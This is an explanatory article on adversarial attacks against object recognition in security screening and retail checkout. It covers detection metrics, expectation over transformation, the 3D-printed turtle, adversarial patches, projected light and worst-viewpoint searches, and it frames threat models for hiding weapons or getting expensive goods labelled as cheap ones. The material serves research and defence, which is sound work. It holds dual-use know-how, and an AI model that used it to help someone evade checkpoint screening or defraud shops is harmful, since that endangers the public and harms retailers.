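# Adversarial robustness of object recognition in security screening and retail systems

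## How screening and checkout systems recognise objects, and what an attack on them is

Object recognition means automatically finding and naming things in an image or another sensor reading. Airports, courthouses and schools use it to look for weapons on people and in bags. Shops use it to identify goods at the till, or to check that the item a shopper scanned is the one that went into the bag. A machine-learning model learns what an object such as a knife looks like from thousands of labelled examples, rather than from hand-written rules.

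Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an object recognition model keeps working when somebody is trying to make it fail. This is harder to achieve than reliability on a random sample of bags or groceries, which will contain few items, if any, that someone has prepared to fool the model.

### From sensor to alarm

An X-ray baggage scanner produces an image, which a computer stores as a grid of numbers. A classifier, the simplest kind of model, would assign one label to the whole image. Research on baggage concentrates on detectors, which find the objects in an image and give each one a box, a label and a confidence score. The detectors compared in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) have two main parts. A "backbone" network turns the image into summaries of shape and texture, often at several resolutions, and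 a "head" turns those summaries into boxes and labels. In the popular YOLOv8 design, the head predicts, for every cell of a grid, where a box might lie, how likely it is to hold any object, and how likely each label is. Many of these candidate boxes overlap or contain no object, so the software reduces them to a short list.

Each box on the list has a score between 0 and 1. The score ranks the model's guesses, but guesses scored 0.8 are not necessarily right 80% of the time; that has to be checked. The vendor or operator picks a threshold, and a box that scores above it raises an alarm. If the threshold is 0.5, a person can hide a knife by lowering its score from 0.6 to 0.4, without making the model label it as another object.

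A person checks each alarm. According to Cani and colleagues, human operators still do most X-ray inspection, and they are prone to fatigue, stress and error. An officer who examines every image can still catch an item the model missed, but one who reviews only alarms will not see that item's image.

A checkout camera works the same way, except that the system uses the label to look up a price. It also has many more labels to choose from. A baggage detector may look for a dozen kinds of forbidden item, while a shop sells thousands of products, many in near-identical packets, and its range keeps changing. One approach is to match each photographed product against a catalogue. *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap* (2026) tests this kind of matching on 5,043 shelf images of 1,865 products, and the system must choose among 2,155 candidates. Human checking is also weaker at a self-checkout, because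 the nearest person is the shopper, who has little reason to correct a mistake in their own favour.

### What each sensor measures

A visible-light camera records light from surfaces, so its images show colour and print but not the contents of a closed bag. An X-ray scanner records how much radiation gets through, which depends on the density of the material in its path. Most scanners in service use more than one X-ray energy, which lets the software colour the image by type of material. They take a single flat view, in which objects overlap.

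A walk-through metal detector generates a magnetic field and senses how metal disturbs it, without producing an image. Wilson, Ledger and Lionheart (2021), in *Identification of Metallic Objects using Spectral Magnetic Polarizability Tensor Signatures*, describe how the voltages an object induces over a range of frequencies depend on its size, shape, electrical conductivity and magnetic permeability. They trained classifiers on simulations of these signatures to tell threats from harmless metal. Real measurements are noisier, with errors of about 1% to 5%.

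Older screening machines distinguish objects more crudely. The National Institute of Justice's *Users' Guide for Hand-Held and Walk-Through Metal Detectors*, written for US police and prisons, warns that metal detectors cannot find non-metallic weapons. It also requires detectors set to find guns and large knives to ignore smaller metal objects, so that staff do not spend their time on secondary searches. Newer walk-through scanners are meant to distinguish weapons from other objects better. Express, made by the US company Evolv, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of concealed objects.

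These differences limit what an attacker can do. A printed pattern that misleads a camera has almost no effect on an X-ray beam or a magnetic field.

### What "99% accurate" leaves open

Suppose 10,000 bags pass through a checkpoint and 100 of them contain a weapon. The detection rate is the share of those 100 that the system flags, and the miss rate is the share it does not flag. The false alarm rate is the share of the 9,900 harmless bags that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all bags that it classifies correctly. The counts below are invented.

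| System | Weapon bags flagged (of 100) | Harmless bags flagged (of 9,900) | Detection rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 0.5% | 99% |
| C | 95 | 95 | 95% | 5% | 1.0% | 99% |

System A can score 99% without detecting any weapons because weapons are rare, and in real data they are often even rarer. SIXray, a public collection of 1,059,231 X-ray images from subway stations, labels only 8,929 as containing a prohibited item, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be more than 99% accurate by those labels. Cani and colleagues report that a later check found prohibited items in another 2,578 images.

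An alarm is also less likely to be real when weapons are rarer. If only one bag in 10,000 held a weapon, system C would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real one, even with the same detection and false alarm rates.

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold, because lowering the threshold raises both. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged in a complaint against Evolv that Express did not reliably find guns and knives at average sensitivity. According to the summary of the complaint in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the false alarm rate rose to as much as 50% at higher sensitivity settings. A vendor could mislead buyers with accurate figures by quoting the detection rate from one setting and the false alarm rate from another.

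Research papers mostly report mean average precision (mAP), which covers many thresholds at once. It combines precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are right, with recall, the share of the real objects that it finds. Suppose a test set contains four guns and the detector draws five boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the gun the detector missed counts as zero. The average precision for guns is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69%. The mAP is the average of this figure over all the classes.

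In mAP50, a common variant of mAP, a predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The stricter mAP50:95 averages over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. mAP is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how many guns out of a hundred a school's system would miss, because a checkpoint runs at one confidence threshold and a high average over many classes can hide a poor result on the one that matters.

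### Adversarial examples

All of these rates describe whatever items happened to be in the test. An adversarial example is an input that somebody made or altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The textbook version starts from an image *x* with correct label *y* and looks for a small change *d* that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\lVert d \rVert \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+d),\, y\big)$$

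Here *f* is the model, and *L* is its loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The limit ε keeps the change to the image small. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase it. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each pixel. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a robin, which a standard classifier labels correctly with 98.23% confidence. The classifier mislabels the photograph after each pixel is changed by at most 4/255 of the brightness scale, too little for a person to notice.

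For security, it matters little whether the change is small. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would need a change indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone walking through a checkpoint has to avoid looking odd to the guard, but doesn't have to match a reference photograph of themselves. A loud pattern on a bag or a cereal box may easily seem normal, even though the change is far larger than any sensible ε would allow.

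A physical adversarial example is a real object that has to work through a real sensor, so the attacker no longer controls the pixels directly. According to *AdvScene* (2026), it must withstand changes of viewpoint, lighting and distance, as well as printing flaws and sensor noise. Other objects may also cover it, as is normal in a packed suitcase or a full trolley. Attackers can allow for some of this by optimising over many simulated angles and conditions at once, but the attack still becomes less effective. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports physical tests with 30 types of printed pattern and 540 phone images, in which the detector's average precision under attack recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to nine metres.

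Detectors perform worse at a distance and in poor light even without an attack, so attack results are easy to overstate. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of attacks on pedestrian detectors, counts a detection as failed if the label is wrong, or if the confidence or the box overlap is 0.5 or less. By that measure, poor lighting alone shortened the detectors' reliable range by two to five metres. An attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended wrong output, therefore needs to be compared with results for the same object in the same place without the attack. It also needs to be based on enough attempts. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, which is enough to show a strong effect but only to estimate the rate roughly.

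### What the attacker wants, knows and can try

A threat model sets out what security engineers assume about an attacker's goal, knowledge and means. At a checkpoint, the obvious goal is to hide an item. An attacker may also want to trigger false alarms, which slow the queue and give staff a reason to turn the sensitivity down. At a till, the most useful goal is often to make the system recognise an expensive product as a cheap one, so that the attacker pays the lower price. This is usually harder than causing just any mistake, because only some errors lower the price.

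Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attack works without access to the model's internals, and there are two main kinds. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. In the other kind, the attacker queries the target repeatedly and learns from its outputs. Recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025).

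An attacker can easily send a thousand queries to an online service, but at a checkpoint each query means walking past a guard. A person carrying a weapon may get only one attempt, because failure means arrest. A shopper can try every day and, if challenged, claim it was an honest mistake. If a trick works 2% of the time and each try is independent, the weapon carrier has a 2% chance of success in one attempt, while the shopper has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred visits. After a success, the shopper also knows which trick to repeat.

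Persistent attackers may need far fewer than a thousand tries. Gilmer and colleagues attacked a well-regarded defence for a model that reads handwritten digits by drawing a straight line across each image at a random angle. They used no knowledge of the model, and the median number of queries before it made an error was six. Reading digits is a simple task, and the defence was built to resist small changes rather than lines. Still, the result suggests that lack of access to a model shouldn't be treated as protection where attackers can easily make repeated attempts.

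Even so, the checkpoint is not the easier system to defend, because a single successful attack there can kill people, whereas a shop can absorb the losses from many mislabelled items.

### Mistakes, tricks and optimised attacks

A missed item can have three causes, the first of which is an ordinary mistake by the model, with nobody trying to fool it. An attacker can exploit such mistakes by submitting an unaltered input and hoping for an error, a strategy Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack". Any system with a miss rate above zero is open to this attack, and a defence that raises the ordinary miss rate makes it more likely to work.

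Simple deception requires intent but no machine learning. A shopper who sticks a cheap item's barcode on an expensive one has not fooled a recognition model, because the scanner reads the code correctly. A camera that recognises the product itself could catch the swap, but it would also give the attacker a model to fool with an optimised attack. Such an attack uses an object or pattern that someone has computed, with the help of a model, to produce a particular error.

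Evidence from neighbouring fields suggests that real attackers prefer simple methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to evade detection.

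This is decent evidence of which attacks are common, but weaker evidence of which are possible. The phishing sample contained only pages that the system had classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any attack that produced a confident wrong answer. The effort and expense of an attack may also differ when the target is a machine at a stadium gate rather than a web filter. But a buyer who worries only about computed patterns and ignores attacks such as moving a sticker has the wrong priorities.

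## The 3D-printed turtle: objects that fool a classifier from many angles

A computed pattern is a practical threat only if it keeps working when the object or the camera moves. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether anyone could make such a pattern. Some had already printed adversarial images, photographed them and found that a classifier still mislabelled them. But they had photographed each image only once, from close by.

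### The stop sign dispute

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, tested printed adversarial stop signs at other distances. They used three standard methods to compute adversarial versions of 100 stop sign photographs against a YOLO detector. The "fast sign" method changes every pixel in one large step, the iterative method takes many small steps, and L-BFGS is a search that usually makes smaller changes. They then printed the signs and photographed them from half a metre and from a metre and a half. The table gives the share of printed signs that the detector found.

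| Printed sign | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast sign attack | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack | 34% | 33% |

At the longer distance, the attacks made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues also mounted a camera on a car's windscreen and drove towards printed signs. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and labelled it correctly in all the others. They argued that a car that combined many frames would therefore still stop. They also suggested that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless somebody could make patterns that worked under most viewing conditions.

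The table supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title. At half a metre, two of the three attacks cut the detection rate by about half. Ian Goodfellow, a Google researcher who did much of the early work on adversarial examples, told a reporter that the patterns clearly interfered with the detector, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. At a metre and a half, the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections left for an attack to prevent. More importantly, all three methods optimise a pattern for one fixed image, without accounting for distance or angle.

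Anish Athalye, then at OpenAI, made that allowance within five days. In *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), Athalye first confirmed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. A classifier labelled an altered picture of a cat as a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the correct label. Athalye then optimised a new picture over random zooms, rotations and shifts, and it fooled the classifier under all of them. David Forsyth, who co-wrote the stop sign paper, told Quartz that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

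The Illinois group had a second objection, which has lasted better. Evtimov and colleagues had made stop signs with posters and stickers that fooled a classifier from several angles. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors on the same photographs and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Evtimov's team had cropped each image to the sign before classifying it, and Lu and colleagues argued that this removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are never exact, so the pattern lands in a slightly different place each time. Since screening systems mostly need detectors, fooling a classifier is only a first step towards attacking them.

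### How expectation over transformation works

Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave the method its name, expectation over transformation (EOT). An ordinary attack looks for a change that works on one image. EOT looks for the change with the best average result over many random views. For a solid object, the attacker works on a computer model of it:

1. Choose a distribution of conditions that the object is likely to meet, such as angles, distances, backgrounds, lighting and printing errors.
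2. Draw some conditions at random and render the object under each, which means computing the picture that a camera would take.
3. Run the classifier on every picture and average the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the wanted label a low probability.
4. Work out how each point of the object's texture, its surface colouring, affects that average, and adjust the texture slightly to reduce it.
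5. Repeat with fresh random conditions until the texture works in most views.

For a flat picture, the problem is:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the original picture and *x′* is the altered one. *T* is the chosen distribution of conditions, and *t* is one random draw from it, such as "twice as large and slightly darker", so *t*(*x′*) is what the camera would record. *P* is the probability that the classifier gives to *y*<sub>target</sub>, the wrong label the attacker wants. 𝔼 is the average over all draws, and ε limits the change to any one pixel. For a solid object, *x* and *x′* are textures, and *t* includes rendering the object.

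The logarithm gives extra weight to views where the attack is failing. Raising the probability of the target label from 1% to 10% in one view counts as much as raising it from 10% to 100% in another. Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, but a small random sample at each step gives a good enough estimate of the direction to change the texture.

Random sampling matters. Athalye and Sutskever tried three ways to make a cat picture that a classifier would label as an oil filter at any zoom from one to five times. An ordinary attack worked only at the original size. When they optimised for five fixed zoom levels, the picture worked at those five and failed in between. The picture worked across the whole range only when they sampled zoom levels at random from that range.

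### The turtle

Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok extended the method to solid objects in a later version of the paper. They optimised the texture of a model turtle so that Google's Inception v3 classifier would label it a rifle, then made the turtle on a colour 3D printer. The optimisation included colour errors among its random conditions because the printer reproduced colours poorly.

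Athalye and colleagues took 100 photographs of the turtle from different positions. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of them, gave some other wrong label in 16%, and recognised a turtle in 2%. After "rifle", the most common labels were "revolver" and then "holster", so many of the failures were close to what the attackers wanted. Their group, labsix, reported in its announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), that the classifier consistently recognised an unaltered turtle. This comparison matters because classifiers can also fail on ordinary objects at odd angles. labsix also wrote that the classifier labelled the printed turtle a rifle "at every viewpoint", a stronger claim than the 82% result supports.

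The turtle showed that such an object can exist, but it is much weaker evidence about security screening. Athalye and colleagues attacked a single classifier to which they had full access. They chose the camera positions by walking around the turtle, so the 82% rate applies to those photographs and might differ for a fixed camera over a conveyor belt. The simulated views covered every rotation but only a narrow range of distances, with the farthest camera just 20% farther away than the nearest. The experiment didn't involve a checkpoint, and the error was a false alarm. A smuggler needs the opposite error, in which the system labels a rifle as something harmless. The formula doesn't rule that out, but the experiment didn't test it.

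Some defenders had proposed resizing or shifting each image at random before classifying it, hoping to disrupt the attacker's pattern. The method immediately weakened this defence, because an attacker can add those random changes to the distribution. Athalye and others went on to break several published defences in this way.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled detectors a few weeks later. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, they used a method closely related to EOT, with frames from real videos in place of simulated views. A tiny change could hide a stop sign in one picture, but a pattern had to be obvious to work across many frames. They printed three patterns and drove past them. The two milder ones worked only occasionally. Against trees, a bright version of the most extreme pattern reduced detections by Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, to 1 frame in 35, compared with 29 in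 35 for an ordinary sign. Against the sky, however, the same detector found the altered sign in 22 of 24 nearby frames.

The group that had seen no need to worry in July had built a working attack by December, although it was neither subtle nor reliable. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled an off-the-shelf detector with stop sign patterns that people would probably notice. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that covering a stop sign with a bag or knocking it down is easier than making such a pattern. This is a good argument against treating these signs as the main danger to cars, but it is less reassuring at a checkpoint or a till, where a bold pattern may look normal.

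### Patches, solids and projected light

Researchers have tried much of what the turtle left open in the nine years since it was made. In *AngleRoCL*, Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether flat patches could work from many angles on detectors that had not been used to make them. They generated the patches with a text-to-image model, to make a detector report a stop sign where there is only a printed picture. Earlier researchers had found that prompts such as "a blue square stop sign" produce pictures that detectors classify as stop signs, but mostly from the front.

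Prompting the image model for a sign "detectable at multiple angles in all directions" made the results worse. Ji and colleagues instead added an invented word to the model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. During training, their software generated a patch, warped it to imitate one of nine horizontal viewing angles, and ran the YOLOv5 detector on the result. When the detector's confidence was too low, the software adjusted those numbers. Anyone with the trained word can then add it to a prompt.

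For the physical test, they printed 25 patches per method and viewed them beside a road from 15 angles, up to 70° to either side. Adding the word raised the average success rate across five detectors from 28.4% to 51.8% with one way of generating patches, and from 22.7% to 65.9% with another. An older type of patch, made by optimising the pixels directly, had a success rate of zero.

These rates probably overstate how well the methods work. Ji and colleagues selected the 25 patches for each method, and the rates are higher than the 36.0% and 32.5% they measured in simulation, where they used many more patches and angles of up to 90°. The prompts also changed only the text or pattern of the sign, so many patches may have kept its colour and shape. Mistaking a red octagon for a stop sign is a more understandable error than mistaking a turtle for a rifle. Still, the improvement from adding the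 word is large, and it appeared on all five detectors.

A flat patch has a weakness whatever its pattern, because it takes up less of the image as the camera moves to the side. The area it covers is proportional to the cosine of the viewing angle, so at 60° it covers half as much as it does from straight on, and at 80° about a sixth. With a solid object, another side comes into view as the camera moves.

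Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, measured the difference on a robot arm rather than a classifier. A neural network steered the arm towards a can of soup using images from a camera on its wrist, and the attack was meant to draw it to a textured mustard bottle instead. They optimised the texture with EOT, starting with distant views to set the coarse pattern and moving closer to add fine detail. For comparison, they optimised a flat patch in the same simulator under the same conditions. The table gives the share of simulated runs in which the arm went to the attacker's object.

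| Viewing angle | Flat patch | Textured solid |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| 20–30° | 54.8% | 62.0% |
| 40–50° | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| 60–70° | 15.0% | 40.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 34.2% |

The solid object also becomes less effective at steep angles, but much more slowly than a flat pattern, and it has little advantage when viewed straight on. A flat pattern on top of a packet may therefore work nearly as well as a pattern all the way round if the camera is fixed directly above the checkout. Lee and colleagues also tested printed objects on a real robot, with 30 trials for each object in each of two settings. The robot's arm went to the attacker's object in 50% to 73% of trials.

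Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, used projected light instead of printing, shining faint patterns onto ordinary objects such as an envelope and a sports jersey. They photographed each scene from 18 positions under several test patterns and used the photographs to build a simulator that predicts how the scene will look under any projection. They then optimised one pattern against three classifiers and all 18 views at once.

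Han and colleagues tested the result on five real scenes, each from 20 new camera positions. The classifiers gave a wrong label in 74.9% of cases, compared with 58.3% and 56.9% for two earlier projection methods that optimise for a single view. Forcing a particular wrong label worked in only 32.0% of cases, and no method could make the classifiers label a teddy bear as sunscreen.

The 74.9% success rate may include some errors that the projector did not cause. Han and colleagues took each classifier's most common label under plain grey light as the correct one, and counted any other label as a success. If a classifier already labelled the object inconsistently from one side, those errors would also count as successes. The 32.0% rate for labels the attacker chose is more convincing, because a classifier is unlikely to give a chosen label by accident.

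### What still limits these attacks

An attack built on a substitute model usually works less well on the target. In simulation, the mustard bottle drew the arm in 79% of runs on the network that Lee and colleagues had optimised against, and in 57% to 71% of runs on three networks with other designs. Ji and colleagues found a steeper drop when they optimised a patch's pixels directly. The patch did well on the detector and angles used to make it, but poorly on others. The attackers who used projected patterns tested them only on the three classifiers they had optimised against, so the patterns' success on other classifiers is untested.

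Some attacks still transfer well. The best of the text-generated patches succeeded in 90% of physical tests against RT-DETR, a detector that was not used in their training, and in 28% against the older YOLOv3. A test on one detector is therefore a poor guide to how well the same patch will work on another.

Lighting may also matter. In one of the robot settings, the attack worked in 50% to 57% of trials under steady dim or bright light and in 37% when a screen cast changing light on the scene, but with so few trials this is suggestive at best. Projection is easier to disrupt. Dark surfaces absorb the pattern, and Han and colleagues often had to restart an experiment after the object moved slightly. They also needed at least half an hour of computing for each scene. For now, this rules out attacks on a bag on a moving belt, though projection might still work on an item that sits still on a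 shelf. Against an X-ray scanner, an attacker would have to use an object's shape and material instead of its surface.

The attacker's choice of views may be the most important limit. EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge, and if the distribution is too broad, no pattern will work across all of it. Within those bounds, covering more views helps a great deal. In a separate test on three new scenes, Han and colleagues varied the number of views used to optimise the projection:

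| Views used in optimisation | Any wrong label | The chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

The new camera positions in these experiments varied widely only from side to side. The 20 positions for the envelope ranged from 57° left to 47° right, but their vertical angles spanned only 20°, and all were between 63 and 75 centimetres away. Ji and colleagues trained their invented word on horizontal angles only and tested the printed patches at one fixed distance. An attack that works in these tests may fail when the camera is placed high or twice as far away.

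That is less reassuring for checkpoints and tills than for cars. The 2017 dispute was about a camera that moves towards a sign and sees it from many distances. A checkout camera stays in one place under steady indoor light, and a shopper can see where it points. An attacker's pattern has to work only within that camera's narrow range of views, which makes it much easier to design than the turtle's.

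## Testing recognition from every viewpoint

A shopper who can see where a checkout camera points may be able to fool the system by turning an ordinary packet, without adding a special pattern. People mostly photograph things from the front and the right way up, and recognition models are trained on those photographs. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, notes that few people would crouch on the floor behind a television to photograph it. A recognition model can therefore do well on a test set of similar photographs and still fail on an unaltered object seen from behind. The measured failure rate depends heavily on how the tester chooses the views.

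### Random poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) chose views at random. They bought about 100 computer models of objects and kept the 30 best, all of things found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light. They first rendered each object upright, from the sides and distances common in ordinary photographs. Inception v3, the classifier that the turtle fooled, labelled 83% of these pictures correctly, compared with 77% of real photographs in a standard test, so poor rendering can't explain the errors it made on the random views.

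They then rotated each object at random about all three axes and placed it at a random position and distance within the camera's view, against a plain background. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of poses.

Small rotations often caused an error. Starting from poses that the classifier got right, Alcorn and colleagues varied one angle at a time and recorded the smallest change that produced a wrong label, typically between 8° and 10° depending on the axis. They drew the starting poses from the random poses, so many were probably unusual already, and the classifier may be more stable around a normal front view.

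For most uses, the 3.09% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. An upside-down bus counted as much as an upright one, and some objects were so far from the camera that they looked tiny. Alcorn and colleagues call labelling an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. But the YOLOv3 detector failed on many of the same poses. For the 13 objects it had also learned to recognise, it mislabelled 75.5% of the poses that Inception v3 had confidently got wrong.

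Later networks did much better. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) describes a test with 180 random rotations of each object. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) report in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* that the best of 37 networks failed on 14.5% of random poses. That test left out the random distances, so the improvement since 2018 is smaller than the two figures suggest.

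### Photographs taken in homes

ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu, David Mayo and colleagues released in 2019, consists of photographs that people took of household objects while following instructions on how to turn the object, what background to use and where to hold the camera. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that it contains 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train most classifiers of the time. On the shared kinds, leading models scored about 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. The licence forbids using ObjectNet to tune any model, which helps to keep it useful as a test.

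Not all of that drop comes from the viewpoint. The photographers changed the rotation, background and camera position together, so the overall score doesn't show how much each one contributed. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, also objects that Barbu and colleagues gave classifiers whole cluttered scenes instead of cropping each picture to the object. This is a good objection to using ObjectNet to measure the effect of viewpoint alone. It matters less to someone buying a shop camera, which has to work in cluttered scenes too.

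ObjectNet is also limited as a security test because its photographers followed instructions unrelated to any particular model's weaknesses, which an attacker would look for.

### Searching for the worst view

*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) automated that search. It used 100 pictures of an object from different positions to train a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns the colour and density at each point in space. The NeRF can then render the object from positions where no picture was taken. The software draws a batch of camera positions, renders a picture from each and runs the classifier on them. It shifts the next batch towards the positions where the classifier did worst, and repeats this 100 times. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works as a black-box attack.

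The software solves this problem:

$$\max_{p(v)} \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p(v)}\big[L\big(f(R(v)),\, y\big)\big] + \lambda\, H\big(p(v)\big)$$

Here *v* is a camera position, described by three angles and three distances, and *R*(*v*) is the picture from that position. As before, *f* is the classifier, *y* is the correct label and *L* is the loss. Expectation over transformation changes the object's surface and averages over views, whereas ViewFool keeps the object fixed and changes the distribution of views, *p*(*v*).

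The last term steers the search toward a wide region of bad views. *H* is the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is, and λ sets the term's weight. Without this term, the search would settle on a single position. A person might be unable to match that position with a real camera, and it might fool the classifier only because of a flaw in the NeRF. Adding the term increased the standard deviation of the horizontal angle from about 5° to 22°.

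Dong and colleagues tested two common classifiers, ResNet-50 and the newer ViT-B/16, on 100 computer-generated objects. The table shows the share of pictures each classifier mislabelled.

| Views | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural views | 19% | 21% |
| Random views within the allowed range | 54% | 48% |
| Worst view found, as drawn by the NeRF | 98% | 92% |
| Same view of the original object | 91% | 88% |

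Almost every object had a view that fooled these classifiers, but a tester who tried only random views would have concluded that they fail about half the time.

They also tested eight real objects, which they photographed with a phone. After finding a bad view of each object, they filmed it from around that position and ran ResNet-50 on 100 frames. The model mislabelled between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven objects, including a shoe, a keyboard and a pineapple. It mislabelled none for the orange, which looks much the same from every side. Frames from one short video are nearly identical, so the results are closer to eight independent tests than to 800.

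The same search produced ImageNet-V, a test set with 100 bad views of each of 100 objects. Dong and colleagues ran 40 classifiers on it. Most scored 70% to 80% on natural views of the same objects, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. Training methods that help against small pixel changes or image noise did not help much here.

ImageNet-V probably overstates the robustness of every model except ResNet-50, because Dong and colleagues chose the views to fool ResNet-50. Other models may fail at angles that the dataset doesn't include. A good score on ImageNet-V is encouraging, but a buyer still needs a new search for views that fool the model on offer.

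### Training on the worst views

An obvious remedy is to add the views that cause errors to the training data. Alcorn and colleagues tried this with their 30 objects and AlexNet, an older classifier. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects of the same kinds it was still 89.2%. AlexNet had apparently learned to recognize the particular objects it was trained on, but not what a bus in general looks like from below.

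This limitation matters less in a shop than at a checkpoint. A shop knows what it sells and can photograph every product from every side, although it has to keep doing so as the range changes. A weapon detector has to recognise guns and knives that were not in its training data.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, used many more objects, with ten in each of 100 classes. They trained on nine from each class and tested on the tenth. Their method alternates between searching for views that the current classifier gets wrong and training the classifier on those views mixed with ordinary photographs. To save time, it updates the search for only one object per class in each round. Objects in the same class also share bad views, because the angles that make one sofa hard to recognize tend to do the same for another.

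The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs and on bad views of the held-back objects.

| Training data | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, bad views | ViT-B/16, ordinary | ViT-B/16, bad views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Plus random views | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Plus bad views found by search | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

The gain is large, extends to new objects, and comes with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but most of it disappears on real photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy on ObjectNet rose only from 35.9% to 37.4%. On five kinds of object in real videos, the improvement ranged from 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points. The classifier had learned from rendered objects, and much of its gain seems to apply only to rendered images. A vendor who claims to have trained for difficult angles should therefore show results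 from real photographs taken with the camera it sells.

*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) applied a related idea to vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text and can choose among labels they were never specifically trained to assign. It tested them on ImageNet-V+, a larger successor to ImageNet-V with about 100,000 images of 1,000 objects. For the largest of three models based on OpenCLIP, an open vision-language model, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 69.8% on these bad views and from 75.2% to 77.3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which reduced the gap between the two from 22 points to 7.5.

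### What newer models have changed

Current models handle unusual views much better than the classifiers of 2019. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a specially tuned vision-language model scored 91.3% on ObjectNet and 95.8% on ImageNet. That 4.5-point gap is far smaller than the 40-point gap in 2019, though the results are not exactly comparable because the newer figures are averages of each class's recall.

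Ollikka and colleagues found one model that nearly matched people at recognizing objects in unusual poses. They used 147 pictures of 51 kinds of object, some upright and some in unusual poses, and offered two possible labels for each picture. A strong earlier network had got about half of the unusual poses wrong. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right label for 97.7% of the unusual poses, compared with 98.9% for people with unlimited time and 70.1% for the best model trained only on images. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and SigLIP, another vision-language model, did noticeably worse on unusual poses than on upright ones.

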